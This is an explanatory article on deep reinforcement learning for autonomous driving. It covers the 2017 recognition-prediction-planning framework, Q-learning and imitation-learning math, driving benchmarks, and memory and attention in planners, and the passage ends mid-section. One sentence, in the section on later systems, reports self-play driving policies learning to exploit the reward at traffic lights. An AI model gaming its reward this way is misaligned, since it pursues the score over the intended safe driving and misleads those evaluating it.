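# Deep reinforcement learning for autonomous driving: dividing recognition, prediction and planning, and the evidence on safety

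## What does it mean to divide driving into recognition, prediction and planning?

An autonomous vehicle is a road vehicle whose software does some or all of the driving. The software turns readings from cameras, radar, laser scanners (lidar) and satellite positioning into steering, throttle and brake commands many times a second. Ernst Dickmanns built one of the first such cars in the 1980s. *A Survey of Deep Learning Techniques for Autonomous Driving* (Grigorescu, Cocias and colleagues, 2019) lists the milestones since. In 1994, the VaMP car drove itself for 95% of a 1,600 km trip. Ten years later, none of the 15 vehicles in the first DARPA Grand Challenge, an off-road race for driverless cars, finished.

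Driving is often split into three tasks, which El Sallab, Abdou and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning framework for Autonomous Driving*, call recognition, prediction and planning. Recognition identifies what is around the car. Prediction models how that scene will change. Planning works out the driving actions that get the car to its destination safely. The group, engineers at the car-parts supplier Valeo, thought recognition was relatively easy by 2017, because neural networks had become so good at detecting objects, and that planning was the hardest task.

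### A pedestrian behind a van

Suppose a car is travelling at 10 metres a second (36 km/h) down a residential street. A van is stopped at the kerb ahead, and beyond it a woman on the pavement is walking towards the road. Her head shows above the van's bonnet for a moment, and then the van hides her.

Recognition turns the camera images and lidar points into a list. The list includes the van, with its position, dimensions and speed of zero, and the woman, with a velocity of perhaps 1.4 metres a second towards the kerb. It also covers the lane edges, the free road surface and the car's own position on the map. Once the van hides the woman, a recogniser that processes each frame separately leaves her off the list.

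Prediction uses the lists from the last few seconds to forecast the next few. A good predictor keeps track of the woman after she drops out of view and passes more than one possible future for her to planning, such as a 70% chance that she waits at the kerb and a 30% chance that she walks into the road.

Planning takes those forecasts, together with the route and the map, and picks a path and a speed. A control layer then turns these into steering, throttle and brake commands. Suppose the woman steps out when the car is 12 metres away, and the car takes half a second to respond and then brakes at 5 m/s². From its original speed it needs roughly 15 metres to stop, so it hits her at about 5.5 metres a second. Had it already slowed to 7 metres a second, it would need about 8.4 metres and would stop before reaching her. The car therefore has to slow before she appears, and to decide to do so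 the planner needs the 30% chance that she will step out. It doesn't get that if the predictor passes on only the most likely future, in which nobody steps out.

The borders between the tasks are partly convention. El Sallab and colleagues count object tracking as prediction. In *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy*, Nebot and Berrio Perez (2026) put estimating other vehicles' speeds under perception, the more usual word for recognition. Grigorescu and colleagues divide the software into localisation and perception, route planning, short-term behaviour and motion control, with no separate category for prediction.

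A driving system is modular when separate parts do the separate tasks and pass each other defined outputs like the list above. Engineers can test or replace one part at a time. An end-to-end system is one network, trained as a whole from sensor readings to driving output. Training adjusts every layer, back to the one that receives the raw image, to reduce errors in the final driving output, so the network can develop whatever internal description of the scene serves driving best. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* that many end-to-end systems still contain readable maps, object lists or forecasts, and count as end-to-end because one driving objective shapes all of those parts. A later section covers the long-running debate over whether to keep the modules.

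### Learning from reward

In either design, the planner can be trained with reinforcement learning (RL), which works by trial and error. RL is usually formulated as a Markov decision process, which has five parts. The state *s* describes the situation: the car's position and speed, the van, the woman. The action *a* is what the car does, for instance keep its speed or slow down. Transition probabilities give the chance of each next state after each action. The reward *r* is a number the environment returns after each step, perhaps a small positive one for progress and a large negative one for a collision. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count.

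A policy π is a rule that maps states to actions, and its value in a state is the total discounted reward it can expect from there on. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, writes this expected return as

$$V_\pi(s)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t r_t \;\middle|\; s_0=s\right]$$

The discount affects how much a future collision influences a car's driving policy. For a car that makes ten decisions a second, a collision five seconds away is 50 steps off. Its present weight is about 0.005 with γ = 0.9, which is too small to have much effect on the policy, but about 0.6 with γ = 0.99.

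To choose between actions, one needs the value of each action in each state. This is the Q function: the expected return from taking action *a* in state *s* and following the policy afterwards. For the best possible policy it satisfies the Bellman equation,

$$Q^*(s,a)=R(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\left[\max_{a'}Q^*(s',a')\right]$$

In words, an action is worth its immediate reward plus the discounted worth of the best action in whatever state *s′* comes next. Q-learning turns the equation into a procedure. It starts with guesses, and after each step moves the old guess part of the way (a fraction η) towards what the step revealed:

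$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow Q(s,a)+\eta\left[r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')-Q(s,a)\right]$$

In the street example, with γ = 0.9 and η = 0.5, the current estimates for approaching the van are 2.0 for keeping speed and 1.5 for slowing, so the policy keeps its speed. It collects a reward of 1 for progress, and the woman steps out. If the best action in that new state is worth −10, the target is 1 + 0.9 × (−10) = −8, and the estimate for keeping speed moves from 2.0 to 2.0 + 0.5 × (−8 − 2.0) = −3.0. Next time the policy slows down. On most passes nobody steps out, and those passes raise the estimate again, so a rare disaster affects the result in proportion to how often it occurs in training.

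Learning also requires trying actions that currently look worse, because always taking the one that looks best gives no information about the others. A common method is to act at random a small fraction of the time. This is dangerous on a real street, which is why most RL research on driving happens in simulators, as El Sallab and colleagues note.

"Deep" RL replaces the table of Q values with a neural network of many layers. A table works for a handful of states but fails for camera images, because almost no two are identical. A network can estimate values for inputs that were not in its training data. The best-known early example, the deep Q-network (DQN), reached or passed human scores on many Atari games using the screen image as input. Training is less stable with a network, because the network computes its own training targets. DQN reduces this problem by taking the targets from a frozen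 older copy of the network. DQN also has to compare a fixed set of actions, whereas steering is continuous, so many driving systems add a second network, the actor, that outputs the action directly.

All of this assumes that the state is known, but the sensors cannot detect the woman behind the van. The partially observable Markov decision process extends the setting to such cases, and a later section covers it along with memory and attention.

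### Learning by copying

Imitation learning, the main alternative to RL, needs no reward. It trains a network on recordings of people or expert programs driving, so that the network outputs what the expert did in each situation. Its simplest form is behaviour cloning. The method scales well because fleets record large amounts of human driving. Nebot and Berrio Perez argue that cars trained this way feel natural to ride in because the network also learns ordinary habits of lane position and yielding.

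The weakness of copying an expert driver is that the model trains on situations the expert gets into but is tested on situations it gets into itself. If the recorded drivers always passed parked vans with a metre to spare and the model drifts 30 centimetres too close, nothing in its data shows how to correct from there. Its next output is less reliable, and it drifts further. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives the worst case. If a model errs with probability ε in the situations the expert meets, its expected number of extra mistakes over T steps can reach T²ε. With one error per thousand decisions and a hundred decisions, that allows ten mistakes, whereas independent errors would give an expected 0.1. A model can do this badly on some problems, but the result doesn't show that it always will in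 driving.

In their remedy, DAgger, the copy drives, the expert supplies the action it would have taken in each situation the copy got into, and the copy is trained again with these answers added to the data. The extra cost then grows as uTε, where ε is now measured in the copy's own situations and u is how much one wrong action adds to the cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. For driving errors that the expert can correct by steering back to the lane centre in a second or two, u is small and the improvement is large. For those that lead to a collision, which no expert can undo, u may be as large as T, and the guarantee is no better than before.

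RL avoids the mismatch differently, by training the policy in the situations its own actions produce. However, it needs a reliable simulator and a reward that describes good driving, and both are hard to create. Current practice tends to combine imitation learning with RL. Nebot and Berrio Perez describe using imitation first to get a competent baseline, then RL to train on rare and dangerous cases.

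### Testing a driving policy

A test can reveal compounding errors only if the policy's actions affect what happens next. In an open-loop test, the tester feeds the policy a recording of a human driving and compares the policy's planned path with the human's. The policy's actions don't change the recording, so if the human slowed for a van and the policy would not have, the policy gets a slightly larger distance error and the next frame still shows the car slowing. In a closed-loop test, the simulator moves the car as the policy commands, and the policy must continue from wherever the car ends up. Open-loop tests are easy to run and repeat, but *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that they cannot measure accumulating errors or recovery.

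Six test beds recur in the literature:

- TORCS is an open-source 3D car-racing simulator. El Sallab and colleagues used it to see whether a policy could follow a curving road with a few other cars about.
- CARLA, which Dosovitskiy, Ros and colleagues (2017), in *CARLA*, introduced, is an open-source simulator of city driving. Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon (2025), in *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, found around 100 peer-reviewed papers that train or test RL policies in it, usually reporting success rate, collision rate, lane deviation or a combined driving score.
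- Bench2Drive is a set of 220 short CARLA routes, each with one dangerous situation such as a cut-in or an emergency stop. It measures driving score and the share of routes that the car finishes without an infraction. Routes average about 150 metres, against 7 to 10 kilometres on the CARLA v2 leaderboard, according to *AdaWM* (2025).
- nuPlan tests planners on scenes from real driving logs, in open and closed loop. Its closed-loop score combines safety, progress, comfort and traffic rules.
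- NAVSIM feeds the policy real sensor recordings and scores one planned path of four seconds for collisions, staying on the road, time to collision, comfort and progress. The other road users replay their recorded movements whatever the car does.
- HUGSIM rebuilds real scenes in 3D and renders what the cameras would see from wherever the policy has driven. Its score covers similar ground to NAVSIM's, plus route completion. *TerraTransfer* (2026) identifies a flaw in the original version, which grades the path the policy planned instead of the path the car drove.

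Bench2Drive's driving score multiplies the percentage of the route completed by a penalty factor for each infraction. In *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) list the factors as 0.50 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.60 for hitting a vehicle and 0.70 for running a red light. A car that hits a pedestrian but completes the route with no other infractions scores 50 out of 100. Under the CARLA v2 scoring rules, each spell of driving too slowly also multiplies the score by 0.70, so two spells (0.49) lower it slightly more than hitting a pedestrian does.

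Wang and colleagues at Bosch also checked whether open-loop results predict closed-loop ones. Across seven systems, distance from the recorded path had no significant correlation with driving score (−0.36, p = 0.43), and the system with the smallest distance error had the second-worst driving score. NAVSIM's score predicted closed-loop results much better, with a rank correlation of 0.90 across eight systems, though it still put some of them in the wrong order. Eight systems is a small sample, and because both scores come from benchmarks, the result doesn't show how well either one predicts driving on real roads.

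The length of the test matters too. In *CLEAR*, Shi, Cai and colleagues (2026) took driving models trained by imitation and trained them further in closed loop with PPO, an RL algorithm explained in a later section. On CARLA routes of one to two kilometres, the imitation-trained SimLingo model scored 13.1 and finished no route cleanly, while their RL-trained version with the same underlying network scored 37.4 and finished a quarter of them. On Bench2Drive's 150-metre routes, the two models scored 85.1 and 85.9 respectively. Compounding errors would produce roughly this pattern, but the longer routes also contain 5 to 21 dangerous situations each, and a score that multiplies penalties falls quickly when there are more chances to incur them.

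### Who is responsible for the driving

The engineering body SAE grades driving automation from 0 to 5 in its standard J3016. Levels 2 and 4 matter most here, and they differ in whether a human driver has to catch the system's mistakes. At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed while a human driver watches the road, stays responsible and takes over when needed. At Level 4, the system does all the driving within a defined area and set of conditions, with no human supervising from the driver's seat.

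A car's automation level describes who is responsible for the driving, and is a poor guide to how capable the software is. Nebot and Berrio Perez describe Tesla's FSD (Supervised), in which the driver picks a destination and monitors the car while it handles the whole trip, including junctions. The industry sometimes calls this "L2++", but it remains Level 2 because a human still supervises. Waymo's ride-hailing service in Austin, which opened in March 2025, is Level 4 within a mapped service area.

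In the van example, the driver of a Level 2 car that fails to slow has about a second to brake. If the driver brakes in time, the failure is recorded as an intervention rather than a crash. In a Level 4 car with no one supervising, the same failure causes a collision. Crash figures from supervised cars therefore measure the combined performance of the software and an attentive human, not how safely the car would drive alone.

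## What did the 2017 framework propose, and what did it test?

El Sallab and colleagues presented their division of driving into recognition, prediction and planning at the 2017 Electronic Imaging symposium, in a paper that partly surveys deep RL and partly proposes a design. The design is a single neural network that takes in raw sensor readings and outputs driving actions, with stages that correspond to the three parts. The group's experiment was much narrower than the design. They trained policies to keep a car in its lane in the racing simulator TORCS.

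### The stages

The framework first passes sensor readings through a convolutional network, which slides small filters across its input to pick out local patterns such as edges. It combines all the readings into one raw input and learns in training how much weight to give each sensor, whereas a conventional system would combine the sensors into an object list.

An attention stage then selects the parts of the scene that matter for driving. El Sallab and colleagues argued that driving decisions depend on only a few things in a camera image, such as moving vehicles, the free road ahead and the position of the kerbs. Ignoring the rest would save memory and computation, which are scarce on a car's onboard computer. Applying an attention filter after feature extraction saves little, because the network has already processed the whole image. The group therefore recommended a glimpse network, which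 chooses a small part of the image and processes only that part.

The recurrent stage uses a long short-term memory (LSTM) network to carry information from one moment to the next. The network learns what to keep, forget and add. In the street example, this stage could keep track of the woman after the van hides her. The group compared the LSTM to a Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking objects. Both add a weighted old estimate to a weighted new reading, but engineers have to tune a Kalman filter by hand, while an LSTM learns its weights from data.

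The planning stage follows recognition and prediction and is trained with reinforcement learning, using either a DQN with a fixed set of actions or an actor-critic method with continuous actions.

### One error for every stage

The stages can be written as three functions. The convolutional and attention layers, with weights θ, turn the readings *x* into features *z*. The recurrent layers, with weights φ, combine those features with the previous memory *h*. The planning layers, with weights *w*, estimate the value of each action:

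$$z_t=f(x_t;\theta),\qquad h_t=g(h_{t-1},z_t;\phi),\qquad Q(h_t,a;w)$$

After each action, training computes one number, the gap between the Q-learning target and the current estimate:

$$\delta_t=r_t+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(h_{t+1},a';w^-)-Q(h_t,a_t;w)$$

Here *w*⁻ is the frozen older copy of the weights that DQN uses for its targets. Training reduces the average of δ². Treating the target as fixed and leaving out the effect of earlier time steps, the chain rule gives the gradient for each stage:

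$$\frac{\partial\delta^2}{\partial w}=-2\delta\,\frac{\partial Q}{\partial w},\qquad \frac{\partial\delta^2}{\partial\phi}=-2\delta\,\frac{\partial Q}{\partial h}\frac{\partial h}{\partial\phi},\qquad \frac{\partial\delta^2}{\partial\theta}=-2\delta\,\frac{\partial Q}{\partial h}\frac{\partial h}{\partial z}\frac{\partial z}{\partial\theta}$$

The same δ appears in all three. In the street example, an estimate of 2.0 and a target of −8 give δ = −10, which scales the correction to every weight, including the filters closest to the camera. Those filters receive no label for the woman in the image. They improve at detecting pedestrians only as far as this makes the value estimates more accurate. So the framework divides driving by function, but it doesn't train the stages separately. No stage has its own training labels or has to output an object list or a forecast that an engineer could check.

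The recommended glimpse network fits this scheme awkwardly because it chooses where to look by jumping from one patch of the image to another, and an ordinary gradient can't pass through that choice. The earlier work that the group drew on trains the network with REINFORCE, an RL method that makes choices more likely when good rewards follow. El Sallab and colleagues don't explain how to combine REINFORCE with the single error that trains everything else.

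The 2017 paper's equations also contain errors. Both the Q-learning update and the DQN loss have "arg max" where the target needs "max". If steering left, going straight and steering right are worth 1, 4 and 2, the max is 4 and the arg max is "straight", which cannot be added to a reward. Another line gives the weights as those that maximise the loss, although the surrounding text correctly describes minimising it.

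### Why not solve the parts separately?

The standard approach in 2017 was to solve sub-tasks such as object detection separately and combine the results. El Sallab and colleagues objected that a sub-task can be harder than driving itself. Semantic segmentation, which labels every pixel by object type, is difficult, and they considered it unnecessary because human drivers attend only to the objects that matter. They also objected that combining separately built parts may not produce good driving. If a detector scores a point for every object found, a car parked across the road counts as much as the woman beside the van, whereas a reward for good driving gives the woman far more weight.

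Both objections support training the whole system on one driving objective, but that objective doesn't have to be a reward, because neither objection applies to an end-to-end network trained by imitation. The group argued for RL in particular on the grounds that heavy traffic involves too many combinations of vehicles and driver behaviour for a labelled dataset to cover. A policy has to crash to learn from a penalty for crashing, so they trained in a simulator.

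El Sallab and Yogamani, two of the framework's four authors, later co-wrote a paper that described the modular approach more favourably. *Exploring Applications of Deep Reinforcement Learning for Real-world Autonomous Driving Systems* (Talpaert, Sobh and colleagues, 2019) calls it divide-and-conquer engineering that breaks a problem spanning many disciplines into manageable pieces.

### Lane keeping in TORCS

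The experiment used an add-on to TORCS that gives a program readings from the simulated car. The network received the car's forward speed and a reading called trackPos, but no camera images. It output steering, gear, acceleration and brake.

El Sallab and colleagues describe trackPos as the position of the track borders. The add-on's manual, *Simulated Car Racing Championship* (2013), defines it as a single number, the car's offset from the centre line, scaled so that 0 is the centre, +1 the left edge and −1 the right edge. A separate reading, track, gives the distance to the edge in 19 directions, up to 200 metres away. If the network received trackPos as the manual defines it, its whole input was two numbers, with no information about the car's heading or the next bend. A convolutional network would then have no image to process, and an attention stage would have almost nothing to select.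 The paper's abstract also mentions simple interaction with other vehicles, but the group doesn't list the add-on's 36 sensors for detecting other cars among the inputs.

Both methods learned to keep the lane. With DQN, the group divided the controls into a fixed set of values, and the steering was abrupt. With the actor-critic, the steering was smoother and the car drove better.

El Sallab and colleagues also found that DQN learned faster and drove better without its replay memory, which stores past experience so that the network can train on random samples of it. This conflicts with the reasoning behind DQN. According to *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013), learning from consecutive experiences in order is inefficient because they are so similar, and mixing in older ones prevents oscillations. El Sallab and colleagues give no figures or explanation for their result.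 Old experience may add little here because lane keeping on one track repeats a few situations, but that is a guess.

In a third test, a network learned without a reward by copying a proportional controller, a simple rule that corrects the car in proportion to its error. The controller kept the lane and limited the speed. It supplied many of the actions at first, and the group gradually reduced the controller's share until the network drove successfully on its own. As with DAgger, the network trained on situations that its own driving had created. The task seems to have been easy, since a simple rule could serve as the expert.

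El Sallab and colleagues report no reward function, crash rate, failure rate, lap time or number of training runs. Their evidence is a short description and three videos. They did not measure the attention or recurrent stages, so the experiment supports only the planning stage, and only on a very small input. The choice of task limits the evidence further, because they argued for RL on the grounds that negotiating with other drivers is difficult, but tested it on lane keeping without other cars, which they call much easier.

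Other groups had already attempted more in the same simulator, TORCS. Lillicrap, Hunt and colleagues trained policies both from a few readings and from images in *Continuous control with deep reinforcement learning* (2015). Some training runs produced a policy that could complete a circuit, but others failed to learn a sensible policy. In *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2016), a policy that received only camera images reached roughly 75% to 90% of a human tester's score after about 12 hours of training.

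### Fixed actions or continuous ones

With DQN, someone has to decide in advance which steering values are on the list of actions. An actor-critic needs no list, because its actor, a network π with weights *u*, can output any steering value, for instance 0.07 on the simulator's scale from −1 (full right) to +1 (full left). The critic is a Q-network that estimates how good that action is. Its target uses the actor's own choice in place of the maximum:

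$$y=r+\gamma\,Q\big(s',\pi(s';u^-);w^-\big)$$

The actor then changes its weights in the direction that raises the critic's estimate:

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial u}=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial Q(s,a;w)}{\partial a}\bigg|_{a=\pi(s;u)}\frac{\partial\pi(s;u)}{\partial u}\right]$$

If steering slightly further left would raise the critic's estimate, the first factor is positive, and the update shifts the actor's output a little to the left in that situation and similar ones.

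Lillicrap and colleagues established the usual version of this method, deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG). It trains on a replay memory of a million past steps and computes its targets from slowly changing copies of both networks. El Sallab and colleagues describe the same actor update for their algorithm, Deep Deterministic Actor Critic.

Lillicrap and colleagues argued that lists of actions become unmanageable as the number of controls grows. A robot arm with seven joints and three settings per joint has 3⁷ = 2,187 combinations. A car has fewer controls, and a list can work if it includes enough values for each control. Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019), in *End-to-End Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Urban Driving using Implicit Affordances*, trained a relative of DQN in the CARLA city simulator. With five steering values, the car swung from side to side and left its lane.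 With nine, it crossed 74.4% of intersections successfully, and with 27 it crossed 75.8%. The abrupt steering in the 2017 experiment may have come from too few steering values, but El Sallab and colleagues don't say how many they used.

### The 2016 study of when to stop an episode

A companion study, *End-to-End Deep Reinforcement Learning for Lane Keeping Assist* (El Sallab, Abdou and colleagues, 2016), gives more detail on the same lane-keeping set-up. It compared Q-learning with the actor-critic on a track with straights and bends. The two did about equally well on the straights. On the bends, the actor-critic followed a smooth curve, while Q-learning steered in separate jerks and the researchers judged it inadequate.

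They then varied the conditions that end a training episode, using the actor-critic throughout. In the least restrictive setting, an episode ended only if the car turned sideways across the track. The other three settings added a rule ending the episode when the car left the track, a rule ending it when the car got stuck (its speed fell to 5 km/h after a grace period of about 100 steps), or both rules. The group counted a track as learned once the car completed ten laps in one episode. Learning was fastest in the least restrictive setting, then with the stuck rule, then with the off-track rule, and slowest with both rules.

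Their explanation is that a car that can carry on after a mistake soon explores the whole track, while one that keeps restarting takes many episodes to get round it. But they discuss speed in episodes, and an uninterrupted episode can contain far more driving than one that ends at the first error, so fewer episodes need not mean less driving. They also warned that a car without the extra rules could learn a bad habit, such as staying off the track, and suggested the stuck rule as a safeguard. A later survey, *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2020), attributes the slower learning to continuous actions, but the 2016 comparison can't show that, because all four settings used them.

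### What later systems kept

Later researchers also combined convolutional and recurrent layers. Jaritz, de Charette and colleagues, including Perot from the Valeo group, trained such a network by RL in a realistic rally game, using only camera images and speed as input (*End-to-End Race Driving with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2018). They included an LSTM because a single image shows no motion and can therefore be consistent with several valid actions. After training, the car averaged about 73 km/h on the training tracks and hit something 5.44 times per kilometre. The 2017 experiment lacks such measurements, although these come from a racing game with no traffic lights or pedestrians.

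Training every stage from one reward error failed in city driving. Toromanoff and colleagues trained three networks this way in CARLA, including a small one of the original DQN type, and all three crossed fewer than 10% of intersections. They stopped these runs at 10 million steps, half the usual length, because the networks were so far behind. They argued that the reward signal is too weak to train a whole vision network. It provides one number per step, whereas segmentation labels provide one for each pixel, or about 83,000 for a 288-by-288 image.

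Their solution was to train the vision layers first, on segmentation and traffic-light state, then freeze them and use RL only for the layers above. The car crossed 61.9% of intersections, or 41.6% when they left segmentation out of the first stage. So segmentation, which El Sallab and colleagues had called unnecessary, was very useful for training. The system did not use the recurrent stage and took four consecutive frames as input. It won the camera-only track of the 2019 CARLA challenge.

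In *V-Max*, a Valeo team (Charraut, Tournaire and colleagues, 2025) removed recognition from RL training altogether by giving the policy the exact positions of nearby vehicles, road edges and traffic lights in replayed real traffic. They used attention to weigh up these objects and road points. Their best attention network completed 97.3% of scenarios without colliding, running a red light or leaving the road, compared with 87.5% for a plain network that encoded each type of input separately.

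Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, likewise replaced plain networks with attention-based ones, in policies that learn by driving among copies of themselves. Their policies still scored below Gigaflow, an earlier self-play system, partly because they learned to exploit the reward at traffic lights. None of these four groups adopted the glimpse network, the part of the 2017 design meant to reduce computation enough for driving software to run on a car's own computer.

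## How do memory and attention help a car that cannot see everything?

The 2017 experiment did not test the framework's memory and attention stages. Memory supplies information that the current sensor readings lack, such as the presence of the woman who went behind the van a second ago. Attention selects from the information the car already has. A planner can use one without the other, and one of the strongest planners of 2026 relies heavily on attention but receives less than a second of history.

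### Keeping a belief about what is hidden

A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) keeps the five parts of a Markov decision process but doesn't assume that the policy knows the state. It adds the set of observations the sensors can return and the probability of each observation in each state. In the street example, the cameras return much the same picture whether or not the woman is behind the van. A Q-network that receives only that picture has to give both situations the same value. Hausknecht and Stone (2015, *Deep Recurrent Q-Learning for Partially Observable MDPs*) note that the resulting error can be arbitrarily large.

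A policy in this position can keep a belief, which is a probability for every state the world might be in. After action *a* and observation *o*, the new belief in state *s′* is

$$b'(s')=\frac{O(o\mid s',a)\,\sum_{s}P(s'\mid s,a)\,b(s)}{\Pr(o\mid b,a)}$$

The sum updates the old belief for how the world may have changed. The factor *O* raises the probability of states that make the new observation likely and lowers that of the others, and the denominator makes the probabilities add up to 1. The best action depends on the past only through this belief, so it is the same after any two histories that lead to the same belief. Roboticists call this procedure the Bayes filter, and El Sallab and colleagues gave it as the classical counterpart of their recurrent stage.

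Suppose a pedestrian is behind the van with probability 0.1. In any camera frame, a moving shadow appears beside the van with probability 0.6 if someone is there and 0.1 if not, perhaps because a branch is swaying. One shadow raises the belief to

$$\frac{0.1\times0.6}{0.1\times0.6+0.9\times0.1}=\frac{0.06}{0.15}=0.4$$

The next frame shows no shadow. A car with memory starts from 0.4 and gets

$$\frac{0.4\times0.4}{0.4\times0.4+0.6\times0.9}=\frac{0.16}{0.70}\approx0.23$$

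A car that uses only the latest frame starts again from a belief of 0.1 and gets 0.04/0.85, or about 0.05. If the planner slows whenever the belief is above 0.15, the car with memory stays slow, while the car without it speeds up again.

The example assumes that nobody arrives or leaves between frames. If there were a 10% chance per frame that the person leaves and a 1% chance that someone new arrives, the belief of 0.4 would drop to about 0.37 before the second frame and to 0.20 after it. The example also assumes that the frames are independent, meaning that once we know whether someone is there, one frame does not help predict the next. Real frames a tenth of a second apart violate this assumption, because a branch that causes a false shadow in one frame will probably cause one in the next. Two shadows in a row raise the belief to 0.8 if the frames are independent, but the belief should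 stay at 0.4 if the second frame only repeats the first.

### How a recurrent network approximates the belief

A real street has too many possible states for a car to update them all, since a hidden pedestrian could be anywhere and moving at any speed. A recurrent network learns a compressed substitute. An LSTM stores its memory in cells, and each cell *c* changes at every step according to

$$c_t=f_t\,c_{t-1}+i_t\,g_t,\qquad h_t=k_t\tanh(c_t)$$

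The forget gate *f* sets how much old memory to keep, the input gate *i* sets how much new content *g* to add, and the output gate *k* sets how much to pass on as the output *h*. The gates lie between 0 and 1, and *g* lies between −1 and 1. The network computes all four from the current input and its previous output, using weights it learns in training.

One LSTM cell can reproduce the van example. If the cell stores half the logarithm of the odds, ½ ln(*b*/(1−*b*)), the belief update becomes addition. A belief of 0.1 is then stored as −1.10. A shadow adds 0.90, and a frame without one subtracts 0.41. With the forget and output gates fully open, the output is tanh(*c*), which equals 2*b* − 1. After the shadow the cell holds −0.20, a belief of 0.4, and after the empty frame it holds −0.61, a belief of 0.23. Closing the forget gate slightly makes old evidence fade, which roughly suits a pedestrian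 who may walk away. A trained LSTM has hundreds of cells and need not store the belief in this form, but the example shows that it is able to.

Hausknecht and Stone tested whether such a network learns to use its memory. They built a deep recurrent Q-network (DRQN) by replacing one layer of DQN with an LSTM of the same size, and they gave it one game screen at a time instead of several. In most Atari games the last four screens reveal everything that matters, so they blanked each screen of Pong with probability 0.5. The network then had to work out the ball's position and speed from the screens it did see. On Pong's scale of −21 to 21, DRQN averaged 12.1 and DQN −9.9.

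Pong was an exception. Across ten flickering games, Hausknecht and Stone found no systematic gain from recurrence, and on Beam Rider the recurrent network (DRQN) scored 618 against DQN's 1,686. They concluded that recurrence is a workable alternative to stacking past frames in the input but has no consistent advantage. Recurrence did help when conditions got worse after training, which is closer to the situation of a car whose camera gets dirty. Networks trained on normal screens lost points when the screens began to flicker, but DRQN lost a smaller share of its score than DQN.

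The training method also limits what an LSTM can remember. Hausknecht and Stone trained on stretches of ten steps and reset the memory to zero at the start of each, which makes longer dependencies hard to learn. At ten decisions a second, ten steps last one second, and a van can hide a pedestrian for longer than that. Longer stretches slow down training, and Hausknecht and Stone estimated that training on 30 steps with ten stacked frames would take more than 56 days. Zangirolami and Borrotti (2023), in *Dealing with uncertainty*, trained a recurrent Q-network to steer a simulated car from camera images and ignored the errors from the first steps of each stretch, when the memory is still nearly empty. They were comparing ways to explore and used an LSTM in every version, so their results don't show how much the memory contributed.

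### Choosing where to look

*Recurrent Models of Visual Attention* (Mnih, Heess and colleagues, 2014) introduced the glimpse network that El Sallab and colleagues later recommended for driving. Researchers call this approach hard attention. At each step the network takes a small square patch around a chosen point and two larger patches, twice and four times as wide, which it shrinks to the same size as the first. The centre is therefore sharp and the surroundings are blurred. A recurrent network adds the glimpse to its memory and outputs an action and the next point to look at.

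Mnih and colleagues tested their network on images of 60 by 60 pixels with a handwritten digit somewhere in each. The network viewed each image in glimpses of 432 values. With four glimpses, or 1,728 values, it misclassified 2.29% of the digits, and with six it misclassified 1.86%. A small convolutional network that processed all 3,600 pixels misclassified 2.31%. Processing a glimpse takes the same amount of computation on a large camera image as on a small one, although searching a larger image may take more glimpses.

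Mnih and colleagues trained the choice of where to look with REINFORCE. The network draws a location *l* at random from a distribution it has learned, and training then changes its weights θ by

$$\Delta\theta\;\propto\;(R-B)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi(l\mid h;\theta)$$

Here *R* is the total reward that followed and *B* is the reward the network predicted, so a glance becomes more likely only if the result is better than predicted. The signal is noisy because the same final reward is used to update every glance. Mnih and colleagues found it difficult to learn a choice among more than 25 separate locations, and used continuous coordinates instead.

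Soft attention needs no such choice, because it gives every region a weight and takes the weighted average. Sorokin, Seleznev and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Attention Recurrent Q-Network*, placed such a layer between the convolutional layers and the LSTM of a DRQN. The convolutional layers divide the game screen into 49 regions and describe each with a vector *v* of 256 numbers. The attention layer scores each region in the light of the LSTM's previous output, turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and averages. Leaving out constant terms,

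$$e_i=m^\top\tanh(Uv_i+Wh_{t-1}),\qquad \alpha_i=\frac{\exp(e_i)}{\sum_j\exp(e_j)},\qquad z=\sum_i\alpha_i v_i$$

where *m*, *U* and *W* are learned weights. Three regions with scores of 2, 0 and 0 would get weights of about 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11. Every step is smooth, so the ordinary Q-learning error trains the attention layer along with everything else. Soft attention left the convolutional work unchanged but halved the number of weights in the network, because the LSTM receives one summary instead of 49 regions.

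Sorokin and colleagues also trained a hard version with REINFORCE, which picks one of the 49 regions at each step. They reported each network's best average score during training:

| Game | DQN | DRQN | Hard attention | Soft attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 241 | 72 | 20 | 11 |
| Seaquest | 1,284 | 1,421 | 3,005 | 7,263 |
| Space Invaders | 916 | 571 | 558 | 650 |
| Tutankham | 197 | 181 | 128 | 197 |
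| Gopher | 1,976 | 3,512 | 2,510 | 5,356 |

The soft-attention agent scored more than five times as high as DQN on Seaquest but less than a twentieth as high on Breakout. The hard-attention agent never learned that the Seaquest submarine has to surface for air. Sorokin and colleagues suspected that the Breakout scores were low because they had trained the LSTM on sequences that were too short, but both attention networks still scored below DQN after they lengthened the sequences from four steps to ten. These results give little reason to expect that adding memory and attention to a Q-network will reliably improve it.

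### Attention over road users and map elements

Many current planners apply soft attention to a list of nearby vehicles, pedestrians and pieces of the map instead of the regions of an image. An ordinary network handles such a list badly, because the list's length keeps changing and its order is arbitrary. Fourteen cars can be listed in about 87 billion orders, and the network has to learn from examples that they all describe the same scene.

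Leurent and Mercat (2019), in *Social Attention for Autonomous Decision-Making in Dense Traffic*, solved this with attention. Their network turns the car's own state into a query *q*, and every vehicle's state into a key *k* and a value *v*. The weights depend on how well each key matches the query:

$$\alpha_i=\frac{\exp(q\cdot k_i/\sqrt d)}{\sum_j\exp(q\cdot k_j/\sqrt d)},\qquad \text{output}=\sum_i\alpha_i v_i$$

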